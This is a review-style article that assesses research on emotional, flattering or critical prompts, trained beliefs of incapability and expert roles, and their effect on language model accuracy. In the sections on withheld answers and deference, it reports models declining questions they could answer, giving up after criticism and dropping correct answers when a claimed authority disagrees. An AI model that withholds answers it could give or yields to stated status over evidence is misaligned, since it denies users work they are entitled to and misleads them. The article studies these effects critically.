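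The researchers then tried the sentences on new tasks. They found that many benchmark questions were ungrammatical, incomplete or wrong, so they hand-picked 150 without these faults from each of five reasoning benchmarks. Six models from 2022 to 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answered all 750 questions with and without an EmotionPrompt sentence. The researchers chose the sentence at random for each task, but excluded "Are you sure?" because models tend to reply to it instead of solving the task.

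The sentences raised accuracy by 1%, with a p-value of 0.74. The largest gain for any model on any benchmark was 8.7 points, for the small Llama 3 8B on common-sense questions, and that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The experiment could detect some effects of wording, since repeating the task text produced a significant gain in both Llama 3 models. However, the significance tests appear to compare total scores rather than answers to the same task, so they could have missed an effect of a point or two. Vaugrante and colleagues did not retest NegativePrompt.

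### "Positive thinking" and school mathematics

EmotionPrompt mixes praise with appeals and warnings. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested more direct statements about ability. Their openings included "You are highly intelligent", "You are as smart as ChatGPT" and two expert roles. They made 60 prompts by combining five openings, three task descriptions and four closing lines such as "This will be fun!", with "nothing" counted as one option in each set. Three open models answered up to 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

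With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-7B averaged 40.3% over the 60 prompts, against 35% with no added text. Llama2-70B also rose, from 63% to 66.2%, while Llama2-13B fell from 47% to 45.4%. When the models had to answer without reasoning, Llama2-70B did best with no added text. On 100 questions, a single score of 35% has a standard error of 4.8 points, and only Mistral-7B's gain is larger than that. That gain is also averaged over every combination, including ones that contain "Take a deep breath and think carefully" and no praise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of praise.

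The best of the 60 prompts for Llama2-70B scored 70% on the questions used to choose it and 39% on 100 others. A lucky choice can't explain a 31-point drop, because even the worst of the 60 scored 62% on the first set. The second set may have been harder, but Battle and Gollapudi don't report a neutral prompt's score on it, so readers can't tell whether the winning prompt helped there.

The models also wrote and selected their own prompts. One of the best for Llama2-70B asked for a course "through this turbulence" and started the model's answer as a captain's log from *Star Trek*. Across two sets of 50 questions, it averaged 59%, compared with 56% for the best positive-thinking prompt. It did at least as well as praise, although its wording had nothing to do with intelligence or mathematics.

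### Encouraging, provocative and critical sentences compared

EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt used unrelated sentences, so comparing their results reveals little about tone. In *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison by writing an encouraging, a provocative and a critical sentence about each of six subjects, such as the model's competence, its progress and the accuracy of its answers. The three sentences about accuracy are "Your correct answer is much appreciated!", "Show me the right answer." and "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes."

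GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna attempted 23 tasks with each of the 18 sentences and with the plain instruction. Fourteen tasks came from Instruction Induction and nine from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of BIG-Bench's harder tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that all three tones improve performance on most tasks.

On the nine harder tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 56.6% with the plain instruction, 60.0% with encouragement, 58.4% with provocation and 58.5% with criticism. Much of the improvement over the plain instruction comes from one task, in which seven people repeatedly swap objects and the model has to identify who ends up with what. GPT-3.5 scored 20.4% on that task with the plain instruction, 33.4% with encouragement, 41.0% with provocation and 36.3% with criticism. The right-hand half of this table shows the averages without that task.

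| Gain over the plain instruction, in points | All nine: encouraging | Provocative | Critical | Without object tracking: encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | +1.8 | +1.9 | +2.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| LLaMA 2 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +2.6 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.8 |
| Vicuna | +2.2 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +2.1 |

There are reasons to distrust this task other than its inconvenient result, which alone would not justify dropping it. Guessing among seven options would score about 14%. LLaMA 2 scored only 2.4% with the plain instruction, which suggests that it mostly failed to give a usable answer, and the added sentences raised its score to between 11.6% and 14.5%, about the level of guessing. GPT-3.5 rose well above that level, but it did so under every tone, and its gain depended heavily on the exact sentence. The six encouraging sentences raised its score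 by between 1.6 and 30.8 points, a spread too wide for encouragement alone to explain.

The claim that challenge and criticism help GPT-3.5 on these tasks depends on the object-tracking results. On the other eight tasks, criticism did not change the average score, and provocation lowered it slightly, with a six-point loss on multi-step arithmetic.

The evidence for encouragement is stronger. It raised GPT-3.5's score on all eight remaining tasks, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if each task were equally likely to go up or down. It also scored higher than both of the other tones on all eight. The sentences are short and share their subjects, so each tone serves as a rough control for the others. This is decent evidence that tone changed GPT-3.5's score by about two points, though the pattern was noticed afterwards, not found in a planned test.

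The other two models don't show the same result. Vicuna gained about two points from every tone, and any extra sentence might have had the same effect. LLaMA 2 gained most from provocation, but more than half of its remaining improvement under each tone came from a task on ambiguous pronouns, where each tone added between 9.6 and 11.4 points.

Chen and colleagues report significance tests that compare the 18 sentences with one another but not with the plain instruction, so the tests can suggest that one sentence works better than another, but not that adding either works better than adding none. The 18 sentences also form 153 pairs, so about eight pairs would reach the 5% level even if all the sentences were equally good.

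### The "max" rows

Like the two earlier papers, Chen and colleagues report a second set of figures, labelled "max". For each task, they take the score of whichever of the six sentences did best. Picking the best of several prompts inflates the result, and averaging over tasks doesn't remove the bias because the pick is made separately for each task. The plain instruction doesn't benefit in this way, since it has only one score per task.

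For GPT-3.5, the critical sentences raised the mean by 0.1 points on the eight tasks other than object tracking, but they appear to add 4.4 points in the "max" row. Some of that larger gain may be real, since different sentences could suit different tasks, but measuring how much would require held-out questions.

### Easy, middling and hard tasks

Chen and colleagues also sorted the tasks by each model's score with the plain instruction. They call tasks above 85% the comfort zone, those between 60% and 85% the stretch zone, and those below 60% the panic zone. The names come from a theory that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they find comfortable.

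LLaMA 2 and Vicuna seem to fit the theory. LLaMA 2 gained between 6.5 and 9.6 points in the stretch zone, depending on tone, but only 3.3 to 4.1 in the panic zone and 2.2 to 2.4 in the comfort zone. However, the stretch zone contains just four tasks for each model. The comfort zone also leaves little room for improvement, since LLaMA 2 already averaged 92% there and Vicuna 98%. A model that scores in the middle of the range on a task probably gets more of its questions narrowly right or wrong, so almost any change of wording could have its largest effect on such tasks.

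GPT-3.5 appears to gain most on the eight hardest tasks, by 3.3 points under encouragement and 2.2 to 2.3 under provocation and criticism. Without object tracking, one of the eight, the gain falls to 1.9 points under encouragement and 0.3 under criticism, and provocation lowers the score by 0.3.

Sorting the tasks into bands also adds bias, because the same scores determine the bands and serve as the baseline. If the model scores badly on a task's first run by chance, the task is more likely to land in a lower band, and its next score will probably be higher whatever the prompt.

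### Asking the model how capable it is

The theory behind these sentences comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used the term self-efficacy for a person's belief that they can carry out a task. People with more self-efficacy tend to perform better, and encouragement from others can increase it. Chen and colleagues therefore asked ChatGPT to rate its own self-efficacy after reading each sentence. They plot the ratings without listing the numbers, but the ratings stayed fairly steady under encouragement and varied widely under provocation and criticism. Two provocative sentences and one critical one produced low ratings at every level of difficulty.

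The model rates its own performance after reading the sentence of praise, encouragement or criticism. If that sentence complains about its mistakes, the model may continue in the same vein and give itself a low mark without any change in how it solves problems. The ratings varied across sentences in a similar way for easy, medium and hard tasks, but the changes in accuracy did not, which suggests that the ratings followed the wording more closely than the performance.

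The ratings partly agree with GPT-3.5's accuracy. The critical sentence with the lowest ratings was also among the worst for accuracy, and the encouraging sentence with the highest ratings was among the best. But a handful of matches among 18 sentences is weak evidence that a belief about ability caused the scores. A better test would collect a rating before each question and check whether it predicts which answers change.

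The replies that Chen and colleagues print suggest simpler explanations for some drops in score. When challenged to show that it was the best assistant, GPT-3.5 sometimes asserted its superiority and ignored the question. When criticized, it sometimes analyzed a hard problem without giving a final answer. Both kinds of reply score zero, even if the model could have solved the problem.

### Flattery and threats on later models

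An independent experimenter later tested six open models from the GPT-OSS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families with nine different openings before the questions. One opening was flattery ("You're the best at this!") and another was a threat to end the session. Compared with no opening, flattery changed the models' scores by a median of −3.3% on GPQA Diamond and +3.6% on a set of Python programming tasks. The threat changed them by a median of −1.2% and +2.6%, respectively.

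A single score had a relative standard error of 8.6% on GPQA Diamond and 2.8% on the Python tasks, so the effects of flattery, about 0.4 and 1.3 standard errors, are not distinguishable from noise. All nine openings lowered the median on GPQA Diamond, including one about the user's grandmother, but they were all compared with the same single baseline run for each model, and a few baseline scores that were high by chance would produce the same pattern.

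In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran a larger experiment, testing four models on 570 MMLU questions with ten runs for each of seven tones. The flattering openings call the model the smartest the writer has known and "never wrong". The very rude ones include "I know you are not smart, but try this." The models could reply only with a letter. Their follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), used the same four models and again 570 MMLU questions, but the models reasoned step by step and all the openings were about 20 words long.

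| Change from the neutral prompt, in points | Letter only: flattery | Letter only: very rude | Step by step: flattery | Step by step: very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | −4.3 | −4.4 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −10.4 | −3.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 |

In the letter-only experiment, flattery and insults lowered GPT-5-nano's score by the same amount, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's score far more than insults did. If models' performance matched the expectations set in the prompt, flattery would raise scores and insults would lower them. Distraction by several sentences of irrelevant text fits these results better, especially since the neutral prompt in that experiment had no opening at all. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score even more, from 82.4% to 71.2%.

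The large losses almost disappear in the follow-up. This may be because the models had room to reason, but the openings also changed, so we can't tell from the two experiments which change was responsible. The very rude opening in the follow-up also includes an instruction to be brief ("without any useless commentary"), so some of the loss for the two Gemini models may come from that instruction rather than the insult.

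Small but statistically significant effects in these studies deserve caution. In the letter-only experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher under threats, with a corrected p-value of 0.004. That test treats the ten runs as the sample, so it shows only that the gain recurs on the same 570 questions. A score of 90% on that many questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, as large as the effect.

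Such gains can nearly disappear when a test is repeated. *Mind Your Tone* (2025), an earlier preliminary study by the same two researchers with only 50 questions, found that GPT-4o scored 84.8% after very rude wording and 80.8% after very polite wording. When they ran those questions again in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%.

Other recent studies test rude or emotional wording with little reference to the model's ability. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude wording with neutral or very polite wording on parts of MMLU. The rude version did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Gemini was the most stable of the three models.

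In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, a modern counterpart to EmotionPrompt, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a sentence expressing the user's happiness, anger, fear or another emotion to the start of questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% without an emotional sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with one. The effects were larger and less consistent on questions about social situations, where an emotional sentence could plausibly bear on the answer.

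None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026, and tests of praise or criticism on such models appear to be rare. GPT-5-nano's accuracy varied by 11 points across tones on the 570 MMLU questions, but it scored above 99% under every tone on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions. Dobariya and Kumar suggest from the latter result that more advanced models are unaffected by tone, though a score that high leaves almost no room for an effect.

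## A belief of being incapable, and answers withheld

When criticism lowers a model's score, the model may be answering worse or just answering less often. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained models to react to everyday events as if they were incapable, then asked them factual questions with "I don't know" as an option.

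### How the researchers trained the belief

The design follows the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which is the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a few core beliefs about the self shape how people react, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. Wu and colleagues used three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites (being worthy, lovable or capable). They use "belief" to mean a pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about experience.

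They combined 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, with questions such as "What went through your mind?" to get 343 prompts. GPT-4o then answered each prompt with a short first-person reply from the standpoint of someone holding each of the six beliefs, plus a neutral reply. The incapable and capable training sets therefore have the same prompts and differ only in the replies. Hardly any replies state a belief outright, and "I don't know" appears in only 4 of the 343 replies in the incapable set.

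The researchers trained six low-rank adapters, one per belief, for each of ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. These adapters are small sets of extra weights that the researchers could switch on one at a time. They kept each model's original weights fixed.

A questionnaire checked whether the training had worked. It describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one per belief. On kinds of questions the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply matching their trained belief 31–41% of the time, up from 16.7% before training. Adapters trained on the neutral replies did not produce this shift. Shared wording doesn't explain the shift, since leaving out the items most similar to the training text changed the result by at most 2.2 points.

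### "I don't know" on questions the models could answer

For the main behavioural test, Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" to the options of 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. They used three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B and one each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all small models. The incapable versions chose "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 points more often than the capable ones. The researchers had predicted that this pair of beliefs would show the largest effect. For the other two pairs, the difference was at most 3.2 points in Llama and Qwen3-8B. In Gemma it was 6.2 and 7.4 points, compared with 11.9 for the incapable and capable pair, so general negativity probably explains part of the effect in that model.

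The two versions had about the same knowledge. Without an "I don't know" option, their accuracy differed by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. When that option was added, the incapable version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the other version on questions both had answered correctly without it.

| Model | "I don't know" on questions both got right: incapable | Capable | Difference, in points | Difference on all other questions (calculated) |
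|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 1 | 9.8% | 3.1% | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 2 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run 3 | 12.9% | 3.7% | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 16.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 11.1 | 13.1 |

The last column follows from the published averages, if they cover the same 817 questions. It matters because a model that had become a better judge of its own knowledge would decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong. These models declined questions they would have got right and wrong about equally. Some of the answers both versions got right were no doubt lucky guesses, but the extra "I don't know" replies look like a general reluctance to answer rather than better judgement.

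The percentages are average probabilities that the researchers calculated for each option, without having the models write anything. If a program draws replies at random according to those probabilities, 20% means one reply in five. The rate could be quite different if the program always takes the most likely option, as many tests do.

The incapable versions were also more likely to stop trying after the researchers told them that their answers to 100 competition mathematics problems were wrong. Their probability of stopping instead of trying again was 9.2 to 13.9 points higher than that of the capable versions. This effect is less specific to ability, because the difference between the worthless and worthy versions was nearly as large in Llama and Gemma, and clearly smaller only in Qwen3-8B.

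### Which belief moved the answers?

All these results compare models trained to hold opposite beliefs about their ability. Neither the main results nor the extended data tables show how often the untrained models chose "I don't know", so it isn't clear which training changed the rate. Qwen3-8B chose it 20.3% of the time after the incapable training and 3.6% after the capable training. If the untrained model's rate was about 4%, the incapable training made it withhold answers. If it was about 20%, the incapable training had almost no effect, and the capable training reduced a reluctance that was already there.

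The published "I don't know" results leave out the neutral adapters, which would have been a natural baseline. They might not have been enough on their own, because training on neutral replies made models choose the "worthy" reply 14 to 24 points more often on the questionnaire. A good comparison needs both the untrained model and the neutral version.

### The belief as a sentence in the prompt

Wu and colleagues also put the belief in untrained models' prompts, as a one-sentence statement, a description of 58 to 84 words, or that description followed by examples from the training set. They ran four behavioural tasks on four models and report that a prompt reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, on the tasks about saying "I don't know" and stopping after being told of an error.

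| Extra "I don't know", incapable minus capable, in points | Training | One sentence | Description | Description and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

The count of 14 makes the results look more uniform than they are. A combination counts as a success if the best of the three prompts worked, and Llama's 4.4 points qualify while Qwen3-8B's 2.2 do not. In Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B, though, prompting worked about as well as training, or better.

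The one-sentence statement is the closest of these to an expectation frame. It had a larger effect on another task, giving up on hard problems. The gap between the two beliefs there was 21 to 34 points, compared with 10 to 21 after training. Qwen3-8B followed the pattern here, with a gap of 32 points. These gaps are larger than the effects of encouraging phrases on accuracy, which were a couple of points at best. But all the prompts first cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, and such a person might well admit to giving up. The effect could be smaller for a model in its usual role as an assistant.

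### One model under several marking rules

If each wrong answer loses *w* points and a blank earns nothing, the attempt-and-accuracy formula becomes

**score = share attempted × [accuracy − w × (1 − accuracy)]**

where accuracy means accuracy among attempts. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) uses a more general version that assigns separate values to right, wrong and refused answers.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide measured values for this formula. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. They then added a fifth option for declining and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

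The researchers also changed the internal activity of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it strongly preferred answering over declining and 25 where that preference was weak. Adding the average difference to the model's activity on new questions cut its rate of declining to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

| | Attempted | Accuracy among attempts | Score, no penalty | One point off | Three points off |
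|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, must answer | 100% | 63.7% | 63.7 | 27.4 | −45.2 |
| GPT-4o, may decline | 43.4% | 69.1% | 30.0 | 16.6 | −10.2 |
| Gemma, pushed towards answering | 93.0% | 53.7% | 49.9 | 6.9 | −79.2 |
| Gemma, pushed towards declining | 33.5% | 59.2% | 19.8 | 6.2 | −21.2 |

Pushing Gemma towards answering, without teaching it any new facts, raises its score by 30 points when errors carry no penalty. When one point is deducted for each error, the pushed and hesitant versions score almost the same, and when three points are deducted, the hesitant version scores far higher.

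Kumaran and colleagues interpret the experiment as showing that a model's confidence causes it to answer or decline. That is plausible, but they built their "confidence" signal by contrasting strong and weak preferences for answering over declining. The signal may therefore partly represent an inclination to decline that is independent of the model's confidence in its answer.

GPT-4o's extra caution was also not very selective. Assuming it answered the questions it still attempted about as well as before, it declined roughly 337 questions that it had got right and 229 that it had got wrong. When it had to choose an answer, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time. Its decisions to decline reflected only part of the information in those probabilities.

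How a test offers the option to decline can have a larger effect than an instilled belief. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on questions with a stated marking rule that gave partial credit for abstaining, equivalent to taking three points off for a wrong answer. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average share of abstentions from 20% to 91%.

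The stakes, by contrast, hardly mattered. With that line in place, Moon raised the rule's confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 90%, and abstention changed by less than a point. So a high rate of "I don't know" doesn't show that a model is taking its chance of being right into account. Two tests of the same discouraging sentence could also give different results just because only one mentions the option of declining.

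### When doubt is better calibration

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, it gets about 70% of answers right when it gives itself a 70% chance. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence can therefore improve its calibration. To score well, the model also has to decline the right questions. If a right answer earns one point, an error loses *w* points and declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). That threshold is 50% when an error loses one point and 75% when it loses three.

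In the belief experiment, Qwen3-8B gets about 62% of questions right when it has to answer. At that accuracy, declining a random question lowers a model's score by 0.62 points on average under ordinary marking, and by 0.24 if each wrong answer loses a point. If each wrong answer loses three points, declining raises the score by 0.52, but only because answering loses points on average, and declining every question would raise it further. Under a rule equivalent to that one, all 12 versions that Moon tested scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

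In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't.

In their second experiment, each model acted as a contractor. It was offered nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned a dollar, an incorrect one cost a dollar, and the results of earlier contracts stayed in the prompt. On average, the model could solve half the tasks, so its expected profit was zero whether it accepted all of them or none.

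GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its expected profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about 50% by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved markedly. The models that improved began to decline more of the contracts they already rated as less promising, though none became much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Declining contracts at random could not have raised their expected profit, because the average contract yielded no profit. Their added caution was therefore selective, unlike most of the extra "I don't know" replies from the incapable models.

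The failures in the prompt are real evidence about which tasks the model can do, so they are not an expectation frame. Barkan and colleagues also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and some of the improvement may come from following these instructions. They had to switch off the models' reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

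Newer models still overrate themselves on practical tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models checked finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success, against an actual rate of 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models gave their estimates before starting tasks in a computer terminal. The overestimate ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 on the easier of two benchmarks to 41 points for the small Qwen3.5-9B on the harder one.

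A discouraging sentence might thus bring a coding model's estimates closer to the truth, though none of these studies tested one. On factual questions, models can make the opposite error and decline too often. Moon notes that in the work by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when told to decline only if its confidence was below 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so further discouragement could only have made its decisions worse in that setting.

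### Giving up an answer to someone else

A model can also abandon a right answer when someone disagrees. Wu and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer after a user objected. In three training runs of Llama that differed only in their random starting conditions, the incapable version changed its answer 37, 11 and 47 points more often than the capable one. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma there was practically no difference. The spread among the Llama runs shows how unstable such effects can be.

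Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, put the low expectation in the prompt. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rated how positive a film review was on a scale from 0 to 1, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved its rating towards its partner's in 59% of trials, and the "senior expert" did so in 24%. When both had equal status, the figures were 44% and 43%. Compared with this baseline, the junior label made the model more likely to yield and the senior label made it less likely to.

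But Barkett did not measure whether the revised ratings were more accurate, so the deference may have improved them or made them worse. The deference may also have been obedience, because the prompts stated whose judgement should take precedence. In a pilot that described only the partners' credentials, the gap between the two copies was six points and could easily have been chance (p = 0.23).

*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on medical exam questions with known answers. The model got 54.3% right without an endorsement. Accuracy rose by 38.1 points when the prompt attributed the correct answer to a board-certified physician, and fell by 35.6 points when it attributed a wrong answer to the physician. A first-year medical student's endorsement changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction. Any endorsement is a hint because it contains an answer, but the difference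 between the physician and the student suggests that most of the effect came from the endorser's stated status.

Models differ greatly in how easily they give up a correct answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites Kumar and Chopra's finding that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Deference in a small model such as GPT-4.1-nano is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier model would do.

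## Expert roles

The argument for giving a model an expert role, such as "You are an expert in physics", is that a model imitating a physicist should draw on better facts and make fewer mistakes. Advice to assign such roles spread soon after ChatGPT appeared. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cite a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that recommends "Act as a" followed by a role.

The gain should be small, though, if instruction training has already made the model careful. Early research couldn't settle the matter. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed the literature and found 21 papers that used roles to improve task performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, and some never ran the task without a role.

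### Experts compared with other roles

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT on the 57 subject exams in MMLU, using prompts of the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For the high school computer science exam, for example, the "task expert" was a high school computer science expert. The "domain experts" for that exam came from other scientific and technical subjects, and the "non-domain experts" from fields such as law. Both models scored highest on average with task-expert personas and lowest with non-domain experts.

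This ranking compares roles with each other, so the task expert may have come first only because the mismatched roles lowered scores. The closest thing to a baseline was four "neutral" roles (student, average student, person and average person), although "average student" implies modest ability. Even so, ChatGPT scored about as well in the neutral roles as it did as a domain expert. Every prompt included a role, so we can't tell whether the task expert would have beaten the question alone.

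A task expert role also names the exam's subject. When Salewski and colleagues switched to the official MMLU prompt, accuracy rose under every kind of role, and they suggest that the subject name in that prompt gave the models a clue. A control sentence such as "This is a high school computer science question" would have separated the effect of naming the subject from the effect of claiming expertise.

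Roles had a larger effect on descriptions. The researchers asked the models to describe bird species and car models without naming them, then had an image-recognition program match photographs to the descriptions. With ChatGPT's descriptions, the program was about twice as accurate when the role fitted the subject (an ornithologist for birds, a car mechanic for cars) as when the roles were swapped. ChatGPT could evidently list a cuckoo's markings, but was less likely to do so when writing as a mechanic.

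### 162 roles and a prompt without one

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added the missing baseline, a control prompt containing only the question and the instructions for answering. They tested open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. The 162 roles were 112 occupations and 50 relationships, such as mother or boss. Each role prompt assigned the role either to the model ("You are a lawyer") or to the person asking ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and each version had a variant beginning with "Imagine".

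In a regression across the models, none of the 162 roles did significantly better than the control. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. More roles lowered accuracy for Llama-3-70B than for the smaller models, while no role significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

Matching the role to the subject, such as using a lawyer for a law question, raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points over a mismatched role. This difference could reach statistical significance only because 162 roles in four wordings produced about 1.6 million answers per model.

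Zheng and colleagues also found that using the answer key to pick the best role for each question raises accuracy considerably. But this resembles letting the model guess 162 times. If roles change the answer to a hard question at random, one of them will probably produce the right answer. A useful pattern would let someone predict the best role in advance. The researchers tried several ways to predict it, including classifiers trained on the results, but most did little better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse.

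The models had to reply with only an option number, so a role had no chance to improve a written line of reasoning.

### Advantage, robustness and fidelity

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Their 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions and included tasks with written solutions, such as competition mathematics. They began by deciding that an expert role shouldn't reduce a model's performance, that irrelevant details in a role shouldn't affect it, and that a more qualified role should lead to better performance than a less qualified one.

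Let M(p, T) be the model's accuracy on task T in role p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy with no role. The three measures are then:

**expertise advantage: Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)**

**robustness: Rob(T) = the lowest Adv(p, T) among the irrelevant roles**

**fidelity: Fid = τ(expected order of roles, observed order of roles)**

Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the number of role pairs in the expected order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, fidelity is 9/15, or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means complete reversal.

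Expert roles helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. This is a lenient standard, because a role with no effect would meet it nearly every time. The best results came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved significantly on 37% of tasks with one kind of expert and got significantly worse on none. With a more specialized kind of expert, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. In history, expertise helped or did no harm for every model, but in physics and engineering it tended to hurt or do nothing.

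The researchers wrote some expert roles by hand, one per task, such as "You are an expert in math". They had Gemma-2-27B write others for each question, at three levels: broad ("math"), focused ("real analysis") and niche ("properties of the ceiling function"). In a regression over all models and tasks, the focused and niche experts produced significant gains, but the broad and handwritten ones did not. Each step towards specialization added about 0.8 points.

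The narrower roles, however, combine an expectation with hints about the question, and the gains may come from these hints. In the examples that Gemma received as a guide, the niche role for a remainder problem is an expert in modular arithmetic, and the one for a shopping problem is an expert in division and multiplication. Both roles indicate the method. Another describes an expert who applies information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is what that task requires. When a model with 2 billion parameters receives such a role, a much larger model has already identified the question's topic.

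The irrelevant roles used to test robustness were 12 names and six favourite colours. They had a significant effect, usually harmful, in 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest losses were the drops of almost 30 points mentioned earlier. Choosing the worst of several scores exaggerates this problem. If each of six colours has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant loss by luck, and the comparisons are independent, about 14% of tasks will show at least one. That could explain the lowest figure, from Qwen2.5-3B with colours, but not the 59% for Llama-3.1-70B.

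The education roles ran from "uneducated" through primary, middle and high school to college and graduate level. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 points per level, or about 3.5 points over the whole range, although the graduate role didn't fit the pattern. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order in 51% to 88% of tasks, while the smaller ones and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant order. Matching an expert's field to the task had a weaker effect, 0.2 points per level. The rise with education level doesn't show that claiming a degree beats having no role, because the same rise would appear if the low levels reduced accuracy.

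Luz de Araujo and colleagues then tried three remedies. In the first, they told the model to use its role's expertise and ignore irrelevant attributes. In the second, the model answered without a role and then revised its answer in the role. The third combined the two. Overall, the remedies weakened the expertise advantage and did not improve robustness. In the two models with at least 70 billion parameters, however, they brought the robustness measure closer to zero and preserved the expertise advantage. Fidelity often declined, even in those models. The researchers suspect that the model anchors on its first answer, which would limit how much any role, useful or not, can change the result.

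### Does a role interfere with recall?

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about factual questions. The researchers tested roles of three lengths on six models, using MMLU, a set of conversations and a set of harmful requests. The shortest role has about five tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), as in "You are a mathematician." The longest has about 150 and describes the expert's training and habits.

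MMLU accuracy was 71.6% with no added role, 68.0% with the minimal role and 66.3% with the long one. The paper's main results cover five models, but these figures appear to come from only one, Qwen2.5-7B, whose baseline elsewhere in the paper is 71.7%.

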